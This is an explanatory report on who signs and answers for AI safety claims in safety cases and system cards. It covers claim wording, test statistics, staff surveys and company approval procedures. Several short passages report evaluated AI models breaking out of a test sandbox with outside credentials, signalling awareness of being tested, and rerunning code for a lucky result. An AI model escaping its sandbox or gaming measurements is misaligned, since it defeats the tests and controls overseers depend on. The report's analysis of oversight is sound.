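# Accountability and Sign-off for AI Safety Cases and System Cards

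## What is signed: safety cases, evaluation reports and system cards

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, test each new model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour and publish their findings. The published documents contain safety claims, which are statements that a risk is absent, low, or kept down by safeguards. A chief executive may rely on these claims to approve a release, a bank to connect the model to its systems, and a government to decide not to step in. Sign-off is the recorded act by which a person or body accepts a safety claim as a basis for a decision, and the named person who does so is the signatory. Being answerable for a claim means having to explain it and facing consequences if it was made without proper care.

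Auditors, mining geologists and civil engineers have long signed, in their own names, technical conclusions that strangers rely on. Whether anyone at an AI company should do the same depends partly on what they would be signing, and safety cases, evaluation reports and system cards differ more than their titles suggest.

### The documents and the decisions they inform

A safety case is the most demanding of these documents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way and setting. The developer writes it before a major decision, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as the board of directors or a regulator. The system is assumed to be unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe enough.

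An evaluation report is narrower and covers one test or set of tests. For example, Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment that keeps a model away from other systems. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This is a clear improvement, but a test result alone cannot establish whether 3.1% is low enough for a particular use.

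A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model. In practice, it combines evaluation reports with some of the reasoning of a safety case. OpenAI calls its card for GPT-5.6 "a detailed report of the work we did" to understand and reduce the model's risks before deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a second stated purpose, to outline the reasoning behind the release. Cards are long and cover many subjects. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes health advice, hallucinations, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and external tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The assessment against OpenAI's own thresholds for severe risk begins on page 71.

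All three documents build on the developer's frontier AI framework, its published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A framework covers every frontier model that the company builds, while a safety case covers one system. Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case must show that the developer followed its framework and also justify the framework itself, by explaining why a model below the chosen thresholds is safe enough to deploy.

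| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation report | The developer's testers or an outside body | Authors and reviewers of the safety case or system card, sometimes the public | One step in a larger argument |
| Safety case | The developer | A reviewer, then the board or a regulator | Whether to train, use internally or release |
| System card | The developer | Customers, researchers, journalists, governments | Mostly decisions outside the company, after release |
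| Frontier AI framework | The developer | Staff, governments, the public | Which tests and safeguards each model needs |

A company makes these decisions when it trains a model, uses it internally, and releases it. OpenAI faced all three in the autumn of 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the model's internal deployment.

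Releasing a model is seldom a yes-or-no decision. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A signature under the words "this model is safe" would therefore mean little, because the claim someone can accept or refuse is about a model together with its safeguards and its users.

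The documents also differ in timing. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised details of its safety testing in the system card "at launch". By then, it had already decided to restrict the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers. A card published with the product comes too late to inform the release decision, but outsiders can use it to decide whether to buy, regulate or complain. Someone who signs a system card is therefore vouching to the public for a decision the company has already made, whereas the signer of a safety case gives permission or advises someone else to give it.

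### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety engineers usually break a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adopts definitions in which a claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object; evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result; and an argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence.

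Take an invented example. A developer wants to offer a model to the public through a monitored online service.

- **Claim:** on this service, the model cannot take over a well-defended company network without expert help.
- **Argument:** such an attack needs a known chain of steps. The test networks require the same steps and have weaker defences than real ones, and the testers did their best to draw out the model's full ability. A model that fails on the test networks would therefore fail on real ones.
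- **Evidence:** an evaluation report in which the model took over none of forty test networks, and a second report from outside specialists who tried to make it succeed.

The claim could be false even if every figure in the evidence is right. The testers may have given the model poor tools, or real networks may have weaknesses that the test networks lacked. A person who checks only the figures skips the harder task of checking whether they support the claim.

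This type of reasoning is called an inability argument: the system is safe enough because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a whole model and, unlike the short example, include a numerical objective and a limit on how long the case holds. They define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Their sketch allows for a year of better tools and prompting and for some further training, after which the developer must write a new case. They do not claim that a case built on the sketch would be sound.

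By a standard statistical rule, 1,800 independent tests without a failure support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below roughly one in 600 per test. Supporting the numerical objective of one in ten million per year also requires extensive reasoning about how often the situation arises, what other safeguards would catch a failure, and how closely the tests resemble real conditions.

This is also the part that developers most often leave underdeveloped. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examined a published template for safety cases on cyber-attacks and found that it supported the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major system card, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's biology tests in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The passages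 he quotes from the card describe an exercise in which teams of specialists worked with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what higher number would have changed that conclusion. Without an answer, a reader cannot test whether the evidence supports the claim.

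The step from test results to real use can also weaken while the results improve. The outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 contained more statements that a test might be under way than those of any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic acknowledges that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. The 3.1% measured in the sandbox tests still stands, but it is a poorer guide to the model's behaviour outside tests.

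### Where the documents came from

The safety case comes from heavy industry. Feakins and colleagues date its first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had meant following design rules. A run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that a company could follow every rule without thinking through whether its plant was safe. The safety case made the company responsible for thinking that through. Aerospace, defence, carmaking and healthcare adopted it later.

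Safety cases have a respectable record, but their effectiveness is hard to prove. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners believe they do, and critics have long warned that they can give false assurance. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that exists to confirm a decision nobody intends to revisit. A signature doesn't prevent this, and may make it worse if readers take the name as proof that someone examined the document.

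The method is even harder to apply to AI, because a classical safety case depends on a system that engineers designed to a specification and whose parts behave predictably. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover an AI model's abilities only after training it, and that a company building a product on someone else's model may find that the model has changed without notice. Feakins and colleagues also object that safety cases for AI mostly start once the model exists and argue from the absence of bad results, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test aircraft did not crash. This objection matters for anyone asked to sign, because a signatory who arrives after training can vouch for little more than what the testers looked for and did not find.

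The system card has a separate, more recent origin in the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short sheet that accompanies a trained machine-learning model and describes its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and system cards have since grown to their present length. Model cards were meant to inform users. Developers did not have to overcome a presumption that the model was dangerous or submit the card to a decision-maker. System cards still reflect that origin, even where developers now use them to justify a release.

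### Five roles that people confuse

Suppose a programming error in a test makes a model look less capable than it is, the company releases the model, and someone is harmed. At least five parties are accountable, each for something different.

A tester is accountable for whether the test ran as described and measured what it was supposed to measure, while a reviewer is accountable for checking someone else's work. Outside bodies are often called reviewers when they have acted as testers. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the research organisation METR all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. Running such a test adds evidence but does not amount to endorsing the company's conclusion. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes something closer to review, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's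 alignment work, safeguards and monitoring under protocols that cover disputes and conflicts of interest.

Yet another person approves the release. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, urges OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the group. The recommendation makes sense only because advising and approving are separate roles, though companies arrange them differently. Leaders who overrule their advisers cannot use the advisers' careful review as a defence.

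The signatory is the person who puts their name to the claim. This may be the approver or a senior scientist, but a company can also release a model without anyone signing anything. Legal liability often falls on the company as a whole. An employee can be answerable inside the company, with their job or professional reputation at stake, even when only the company can be sued. A company may also be liable for a claim that no one inside it remembers accepting.

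One person can hold several of these roles. Buhl and colleagues note that in some industries a regulator both reviews the safety case and makes the decision. Some combinations are worse than others. For example, someone who writes a test and also signs off its conclusion is judging their own work.

### Who stands behind two current cards

The GPT-6.2 card, which OpenAI published on November 17, 2026, attributes its conclusions to "we". The passages reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* say "we determined" that both models in the release meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry. They use the same phrase for the conclusion that the larger model, Astra, meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol does not.

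Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, follows the same pattern. It states that "we treat" the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. It gives "our overall assessment" that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, is low. Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 in November.

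The company is answerable for these statements, at least in the sense that it published them, but the statements differ in kind. "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" reports the result of a search, and a diligent person could confirm it from the records. "The risk is low" is a judgement about the world. None of the sentences stating these conclusions identifies a person who reached or accepted them. A list of contributors would not show who accepted the result, because it records only who did the work.

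The gap matters most where the judgement is close. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures do not show AI sustaining a doubling of the company's pace of development. METR later estimated that AI research inside Anthropic had accelerated by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. Mowshowitz cites that estimate in disputing Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the related threshold. Anthropic may well have good reasons for its decision, but "we" could mean the evaluation team, the executive in charge of the release or the board, and each would owe a different explanation.

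Sign-off raises three questions. Who should be accountable for a safety claim, a named person or whoever holds a particular office? How well must that person understand the tests and the reasoning when specialists, and increasingly AI systems, do much of the work? And what must the developer disclose so that people who weren't involved can see the basis for the conclusion?

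## Stating a safety claim precisely enough to sign

Suppose an executive signs the sentence "our safeguards against cyber misuse are robust". A month later, a customer uses the model to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The executive can reply that "robust" never meant perfect, or that the sentence described the model as it stood at release. Because the sentence did not rule anything out, nobody can show that the executive was wrong or hold anyone accountable for the claim.

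Published system cards contain many sentences of this kind. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what OpenAI meant to establish with the claims in its August 2025 GPT-5 system card. Two annotators collected 74 claims and, together with a third expert, inferred 22 unstated requirements behind them.

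The support was uneven, with 29 claims about chemical and biological weapons and only one about fairness. For fairness, OpenAI named a benchmark and gave the scores but did not define "fair." Nine of the 22 requirements compare GPT-5 with earlier models, such as the requirement that it produce fewer hallucinations. A signatory could confirm such a comparison without knowing whether GPT-5 is good enough.

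The study covers one card, now more than a year old, and the researchers reconstructed the requirements themselves. One requires GPT-5 to "maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", although OpenAI's framework treats self-improvement as a risk. The researchers may have misread the card. But if three careful readers can take it to mean nearly the opposite of what the developer intended, nobody could hold a signatory to its wording.

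### What a signable claim states

A safety claim is ready to sign when someone who didn't write it can tell what would make it false. Suppose a fictional developer offers a model called Larch 3.2 through a public chat service, with a filter that checks requests and replies. The developer wants to claim that its safeguards fail on fewer than 1% of requests for ransomware.

| Element | In the fictional claim |
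|---|---|
| Model version and setting | Larch 3.2 on the public chat service, with the standard filter switched on |
| Threat | A person who cannot program obtains working ransomware |
| Threshold | Safeguards fail on fewer than 1% of requests for ransomware; a failure is a reply that two security engineers agree contains working code |
| Confidence | 95%, from 300 test requests |
| Conditions | Requests in English from ordinary accounts, whose users cannot retrain the model |
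| Lapse | March 31, 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model or the filter, or if someone publishes a way round the filter |

Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, proposes a similar test that covers a claim's subject, scope, threat model, threshold, evidence and "decision consequence". The last item is useful because if missing the 1% threshold would not delay the release or restrict the product, the threshold only describes the model. The framework is one person's proposal and not an adopted standard, but it also separates how well a document states a claim from how good the evidence is, which signatories need to do. The table above would score well for how it states the claim even if the 300 tests were worthless.

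Developers often express their confidence in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models covered. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Several independent pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them does. To check whether these four do, a signatory would have to know roughly what probability each phrase stands for and how much the four claims overlap.

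The lapse date matters because products change under the same name. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. Anthropic may well be right, since many of the old blocks could have been false alarms. Still, a failure rate signed for Fable 5.1 doesn't cover Fable 5.2, so somebody would have to run the tests again.

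### Facts, inferences, judgements and forecasts

What a signature can mean also depends on how anyone could know that the claim is true.

"The safeguards failed on none of the 300 test requests" is a reported fact. The signatory vouches that it matches the records. If the records contain a failure, the statement is false, even if the signatory was honest.

"The safeguards fail on fewer than 1% of such requests" is an inference from tests, because it covers requests nobody has tried. Someone who signs this claim vouches for the calculation and for having examined its assumptions. The claim can be false even if everyone was careful, because a method with 95% confidence produces a bound that is too low in up to one case in twenty.

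"The remaining risk is acceptable" is an expert judgement, and two competent people can disagree about it given the same evidence. A signature can mean that the signatory believes the judgement, has given their reasons, and has considered the evidence against it. The law is more lenient towards a mistaken opinion than towards a misstated fact. A judgement is much easier to examine later if the signatory wrote down beforehand what result would have changed it.

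In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic expected "with high probability" that models "in the near future could cross" one of its thresholds. This forecast has no date or number, and because it says "could", it would not be wrong even if no model ever crossed. A signable version would give, say, a 70% probability that a model trained by a specific date will cross the threshold. One outcome cannot prove a 70% forecast wrong, but the outcomes of fifty such forecasts would show whether the forecaster's probabilities are reliable. The signer vouches that the probability was their honest estimate when they signed.

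System cards often run all four together in one paragraph. A sign-off statement can separate them by labelling each sentence.

### Three hundred tests

The developer of Larch 3.2 sends the service 300 requests for ransomware, and the safeguards fail on none of them. How high could the true failure rate still be?

If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 tests is (1 − p)^300. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

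(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is just under 1.0%, so the test supports the claim. The margin is very small, since 299 is the smallest number of clean tests that would be enough.

Now suppose the safeguards fail twice. The observed rate is 2 in 300, or 0.67%, and a hurried reader might conclude that the claim holds. But a small sample can flatter a system by luck. The bound is now the value of p at which the chance of two or fewer failures is 5%:

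(1 − p)^300 + 300p(1 − p)^299 + 44,850p²(1 − p)^298 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.021

The developer wants to claim a failure rate of 1%, but safeguards that fail on 2% of requests would produce a result this good about 6% of the time, so the claim is unsupported. It may still be true, and a larger test could show it.

| Failures in 300 tests | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Tests needed, with that many failures, for a bound below 1% |
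|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.1% | 628 |

The test is hard to pass, even for safeguards well within the claim. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, they would get through 300 requests without a failure only 22% of the time. A team that believes in its product will be tempted to adjust something minor and try again. If the true rate is exactly 1%, a single run has a 5% chance of showing no failures, but ten runs have a 40% chance of producing at least one such result. The signatory therefore needs to know how many times the team ran the test and whether it fixed the number of requests in advance.

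The formula accounts only for chance. It assumes that the 300 requests resemble what real users will send, which no calculation on the test results can confirm. If the testers wrote thirty requests and reworded each one ten times, they may have closer to thirty independent tests, for which the bound is 9.5%. If the graders overlook one failure in five, the bound for a clean run rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%. Real attackers are a bigger problem because they search for a request that works, repeat it, and pass it on, rather than sending a random selection.

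A 1% failure rate may be too high even when the evidence for it is strong. If the service receives 20,000 requests for ransomware a month, the claim allows almost 200 failures. Whether that is tolerable is a judgement that depends on how much damage one failure does.

A careful signatory might therefore sign three statements instead of one. The first is that the safeguards did not fail on any of the 300 requests in the test, which was run once. The second is that if real requests resemble the test requests, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The third is the signatory's judgment that real requests do resemble the test requests, except for those from skilled attackers, which the claim does not cover.

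### A conclusion that rested on sixteen colleagues

Some of the most important safety claims aren't based on a failure rate. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it had to decide whether the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning the model could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had misalignment risks under control.

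Anthropic could no longer answer the question with automated tests, because Opus 4.6 had passed most of them. One test was to speed up a piece of code, and Anthropic had estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with experimental tooling and 190-fold with the standard set-up. Anthropic therefore based its determination mainly on a survey of sixteen members of its technical staff.

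The survey asked whether three months of work on the tooling around the model would, more likely than not, enable it to take over an entry-level researcher's job. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Some of the five who said yes had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reports that each either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. The published result was that "0 of 16" believed the model could qualify. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would change the outcome. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying Anthropic's framework, made the decision.

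METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this evidence. The most serious is that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A person who thought the chance was 45% and a person who thought it was zero would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result cannot support the conclusion that the risk is very low. METR also objected that the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which may have nudged people towards a reassuring answer.

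Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers pointed to higher risk. METR considers this a minor fault and found no sign of strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never answered the question directly. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting that missing answer as a no. To be accurate, Anthropic needed to report that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer.

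METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A signatory who relied only on the survey would have reached the correct conclusion without enough evidence for it.

The surveyed staff gave forecasts about what three months of work on tooling would achieve. Anthropic reported a count of those forecasts, which is a fact, and used it to support a judgement about the model. Someone could have signed the count if it had been correct. But by the bound from the previous example, even if the sixteen had been a random sample and all had said no from the start, up to 17% of the technical staff could still have disagreed. The judgement needed its own signature, with its other grounds set out, such as the staff's reports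 that the model struggled to manage week-long tasks.

### What replaced the survey

Anthropic ran a similar survey for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, but gave it much less weight. One of eighteen people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to with three months of work. Anthropic suspected that clarifying conversations would lower these numbers, as they had before, but it published the raw answers without holding any. Publishing the raw answers is more trustworthy, even though the result looks worse.

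The conclusion now rested mainly on a "qualitative judgment made by our Responsible Scaling Officer", based on conversations with employees and on watching research in progress. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this judgement is hard to show others, and published examples of the model's mistakes instead. In one, the model reran identical code around 160 times in search of a lucky measurement. The card comes closer to a signed judgement than most because a reader can tell which officer formed the view, but it is still unclear what evidence would have led that officer to decide otherwise.

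Anthropic had also changed the threshold. A model now crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. METR had pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, and the new threshold covers that case. It also depends on a rate, which people can at least try to measure, instead of on opinions.

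Surveys were still used to answer a related question, how much more productive the models make Anthropic's staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complains that almost nothing is public about how the company ran one of these surveys, including what it asked. Productivity is also a poor proxy for the pace of progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's best internal model told METR in the autumn that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated from benchmark scores that progress itself was 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

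The 95% interval around that estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2, so the measurement cannot show whether the pace has doubled. The threshold also counts only the part of the speed-up that AI caused, and determining that part takes further judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence METR saw but could not publish has several plausible interpretations. Moving from a survey to a measurement made the claim more precise, but it still depends on judgement. Mowshowitz writes that in close calls Anthropic gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe", though he concedes that the decisions are mostly good.

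*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two statements Anthropic made about the same threshold. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, stated that the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, in an amendment to its share-offering prospectus, the company told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is a judgement about one model and the second is largely a forecast about the company. A person asked to sign that "the threshold has been met" would have to ask which of these claims they were signing.

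## Deciding who answers for the claim

After wording a claim precisely, a developer still has to decide who signs it. At the fictional company behind Larch 3.2, either the engineer who wrote the 300 ransomware requests or the chief executive could sign. The engineer knows exactly what the test covered but has no say over the launch, while the chief executive can cancel the launch but has probably read at most a page about the test.

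Candidates to answer for a safety claim differ in their knowledge of the evidence, their power to stop the release, their independence from commercial pressure, and what they stand to lose if the claim is wrong. Someone who doesn't know the evidence cannot tell when it is wrong, and someone who cannot stop the release can only give advice. Independence matters because a company earns nothing from a model it holds back. People with nothing to lose have little reason to check the evidence carefully.

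### Seven candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge of the evidence | Power to stop the release | Independence from commercial pressure | Something to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test author | Very good, for one test | None | Low, and judges their own work | Job, professional reputation |
| Technical lead | Good, for one field such as cybersecurity | Can delay it | Low | Job, professional reputation |
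| Designated safety officer | Broad, but mostly second-hand | Whatever the company grants | Moderate, if the chief executive cannot easily replace them | A career that depends on being trusted about safety |
| Chief executive | Summaries | Full | Very low | Position, wealth, reputation |
| Board | Shorter summaries | Full, but seldom used | Moderate | Seat, reputation |
| Company as a whole | Complete, but spread over hundreds of people | Full | None | Money, customers |
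| Outside evaluator | Good, for what the company shows them | None | High, unless they depend on the company for work or access | Reputation, future access |

These ratings describe the usual case, and a company can change many of them. It can give its safety officer a veto, or allow only the board to dismiss that officer. Knowledge is harder to supply, because a board can't gain an understanding of cybersecurity tests by changing the company's rules.

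Test authors can vouch for what happened in their test because they know it best, but the safety claim usually covers more than that test. A junior engineer who signed that the whole model was safe to release would be making a promise they had little power to keep.

A chief executive has the power to delay a release, but a delay can lose the company customers next week, while the harm from a bad release may never happen. It makes sense for the law to pursue the company as a whole, because it can pay a fine that would bankrupt any employee. But an individual still has to consider, before the release, whether the test requests were realistic, and perhaps nobody will if it isn't anyone's job.

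Outside evaluators are more independent, but real independence is hard to achieve. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an organisation that reviews the company's risk assessments may have no financial interest in Anthropic. The same rule applies to the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation, who also may not have close personal ties to anyone who works at Anthropic. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Because the field is so small, that could rule out some of the best-informed candidates. Even a fully independent reviewer can only publish objections, because the company makes the decision.

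A designated safety officer comes closest to meeting all four criteria, but only if the company gives the officer authority and protects them when they use it.

### What the companies have arranged

Anthropic sets out its approval procedure in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose current version took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's equivalent is the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

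| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who stands above the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal specialists, who draft the risk assessment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which hear of the decision afterwards and must approve it in one situation |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | "OpenAI Leadership" | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
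| Google DeepMind | Not specified in the framework | "The appropriate governance function" | Not specified in the framework |

Anthropic's arrangement is the most detailed. It applies to Risk Reports, which cover all its public models and appear every three to six months. Specialists draft the report, colleagues comment on it, and the two approvers receive the comments with the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, later receive the same comments, so an employee's objection can reach people above the executives who dismissed it.

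The board and the trust must approve a report when Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its own models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. A company under commercial pressure will find this argument tempting, so it makes sense not to leave the decision to the executives alone.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on training and release, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and receives reports of violations. One person therefore helps write the rules, decides what they mean, and judges whether a model satisfies them. As checks on this power, reports about the officer's own conduct go to at least one board member, and an outside firm reviews roughly once a year whether the company followed its procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right. The approval procedure does not cover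 what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

Outsiders have a limited role. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), the trust has been able to request an external review and has had to approve the reviewers. A review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the conclusion. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. It is the same AI research threshold on which Anthropic made different statements to investors and in a system card in November, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a model now meets it.

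According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group can recommend anything from approval to further tests or stronger protections. Leadership can reject that advice. It may also accept residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, according to Samadi's *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (2026). But "leadership" could mean one person or ten, so if it overruled the group, an outsider would not know whom to ask for the reasons.

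OpenAI's board committee is easier to identify. According to Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, it gained the authority in 2024 to delay launches. Zico Kolter chaired it at the time, and the other members included Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. On paper, the committee can stop a release and has some distance from the people who sell the product, but it still depends on briefings from the executives it oversees.

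These arrangements may be changing. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI promises a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, but adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. The wording may be loose, or it may mean that the group does not see every decision.

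Teams also change, and a person is easier to find after a reorganisation than a team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a disputed case in which the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remains.

When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a named person explained why. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain may or may not have made the decision, and it is easier to put a name to a decision to hold a model back than to a decision to release one.

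Google DeepMind's framework is the vaguest of the three. An unnamed "governance function" decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, judges safety cases, and can allow a small, low-risk release without the usual assessment of dangerous capabilities. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the one-paragraph governance section "thin", which seems fair.

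The company has been more specific elsewhere. Google (2026) reports that a Launch Review forum at DeepMind approves model releases, and that a separate council on artificial general intelligence includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google DeepMind's undated web page *Responsibility & Safety* names Lila Ibrahim and Helen King as co-chairs of another council, which evaluates the company's research and projects. The framework does not connect any of these bodies to the "governance function" that accepts the risk.

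Much less is clear about Meta and xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies as of December 2025, lists accountability provisions for all twelve, but its definition includes mere intentions to set up oversight. In the passages METR quotes on dangerous capabilities, Meta promises to stop development if a model "is assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold" and the company cannot reduce the risk, but does not say who makes the assessment. xAI refers to procedures that it "may utilize". Neither passage identifies who recommends a decision, who makes it or who can overrule it.

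None of the approval rules at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind names an individual. That is reasonable because a framework should outlast the people who apply it. But if the rules give only a role, the record of each release has to show who held that role and what they accepted.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

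Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed, what they knew, and what they could have done. Ignorance is an excuse only for someone who was not at fault for being ignorant. He rejected two common alternatives. One is to hold the person at the top responsible for everything, but that person may not have known about the mistake or been able to prevent it, and publicly "taking responsibility" can become a ritual that has no consequences. The other is to blame the organisation collectively, which treats an official who objected the same as one who went along.

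Suppose the engineer testing Larch 3.2 wrote 30 requests for ransomware and reworded each one until she had 300. She noted the rewording in the test plan. The statistician received a spreadsheet with 300 rows and calculated an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, which was far too low. The safety officer read "no failures in 300 tests, 95% confidence" and recommended the release. The chief executive agreed.

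After a customer uses Larch to attack a hospital, all four can truthfully say they did what the company asked. The rewording was no secret, but nobody had the job of asking whether the 300 requests amounted to 300 separate tests.

Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She added that people who build or use software can also blame the computer. That excuse is even easier to make when the product is a model that nobody fully understands.

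Dividing up responsibility before anything goes wrong is part of the remedy. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, lists responsibilities for risk that include oversight, ownership, support and assurance. With such a division, the ransomware risk would have had an owner, but an owner who never has to vouch for a specific statement could still miss the rewording.

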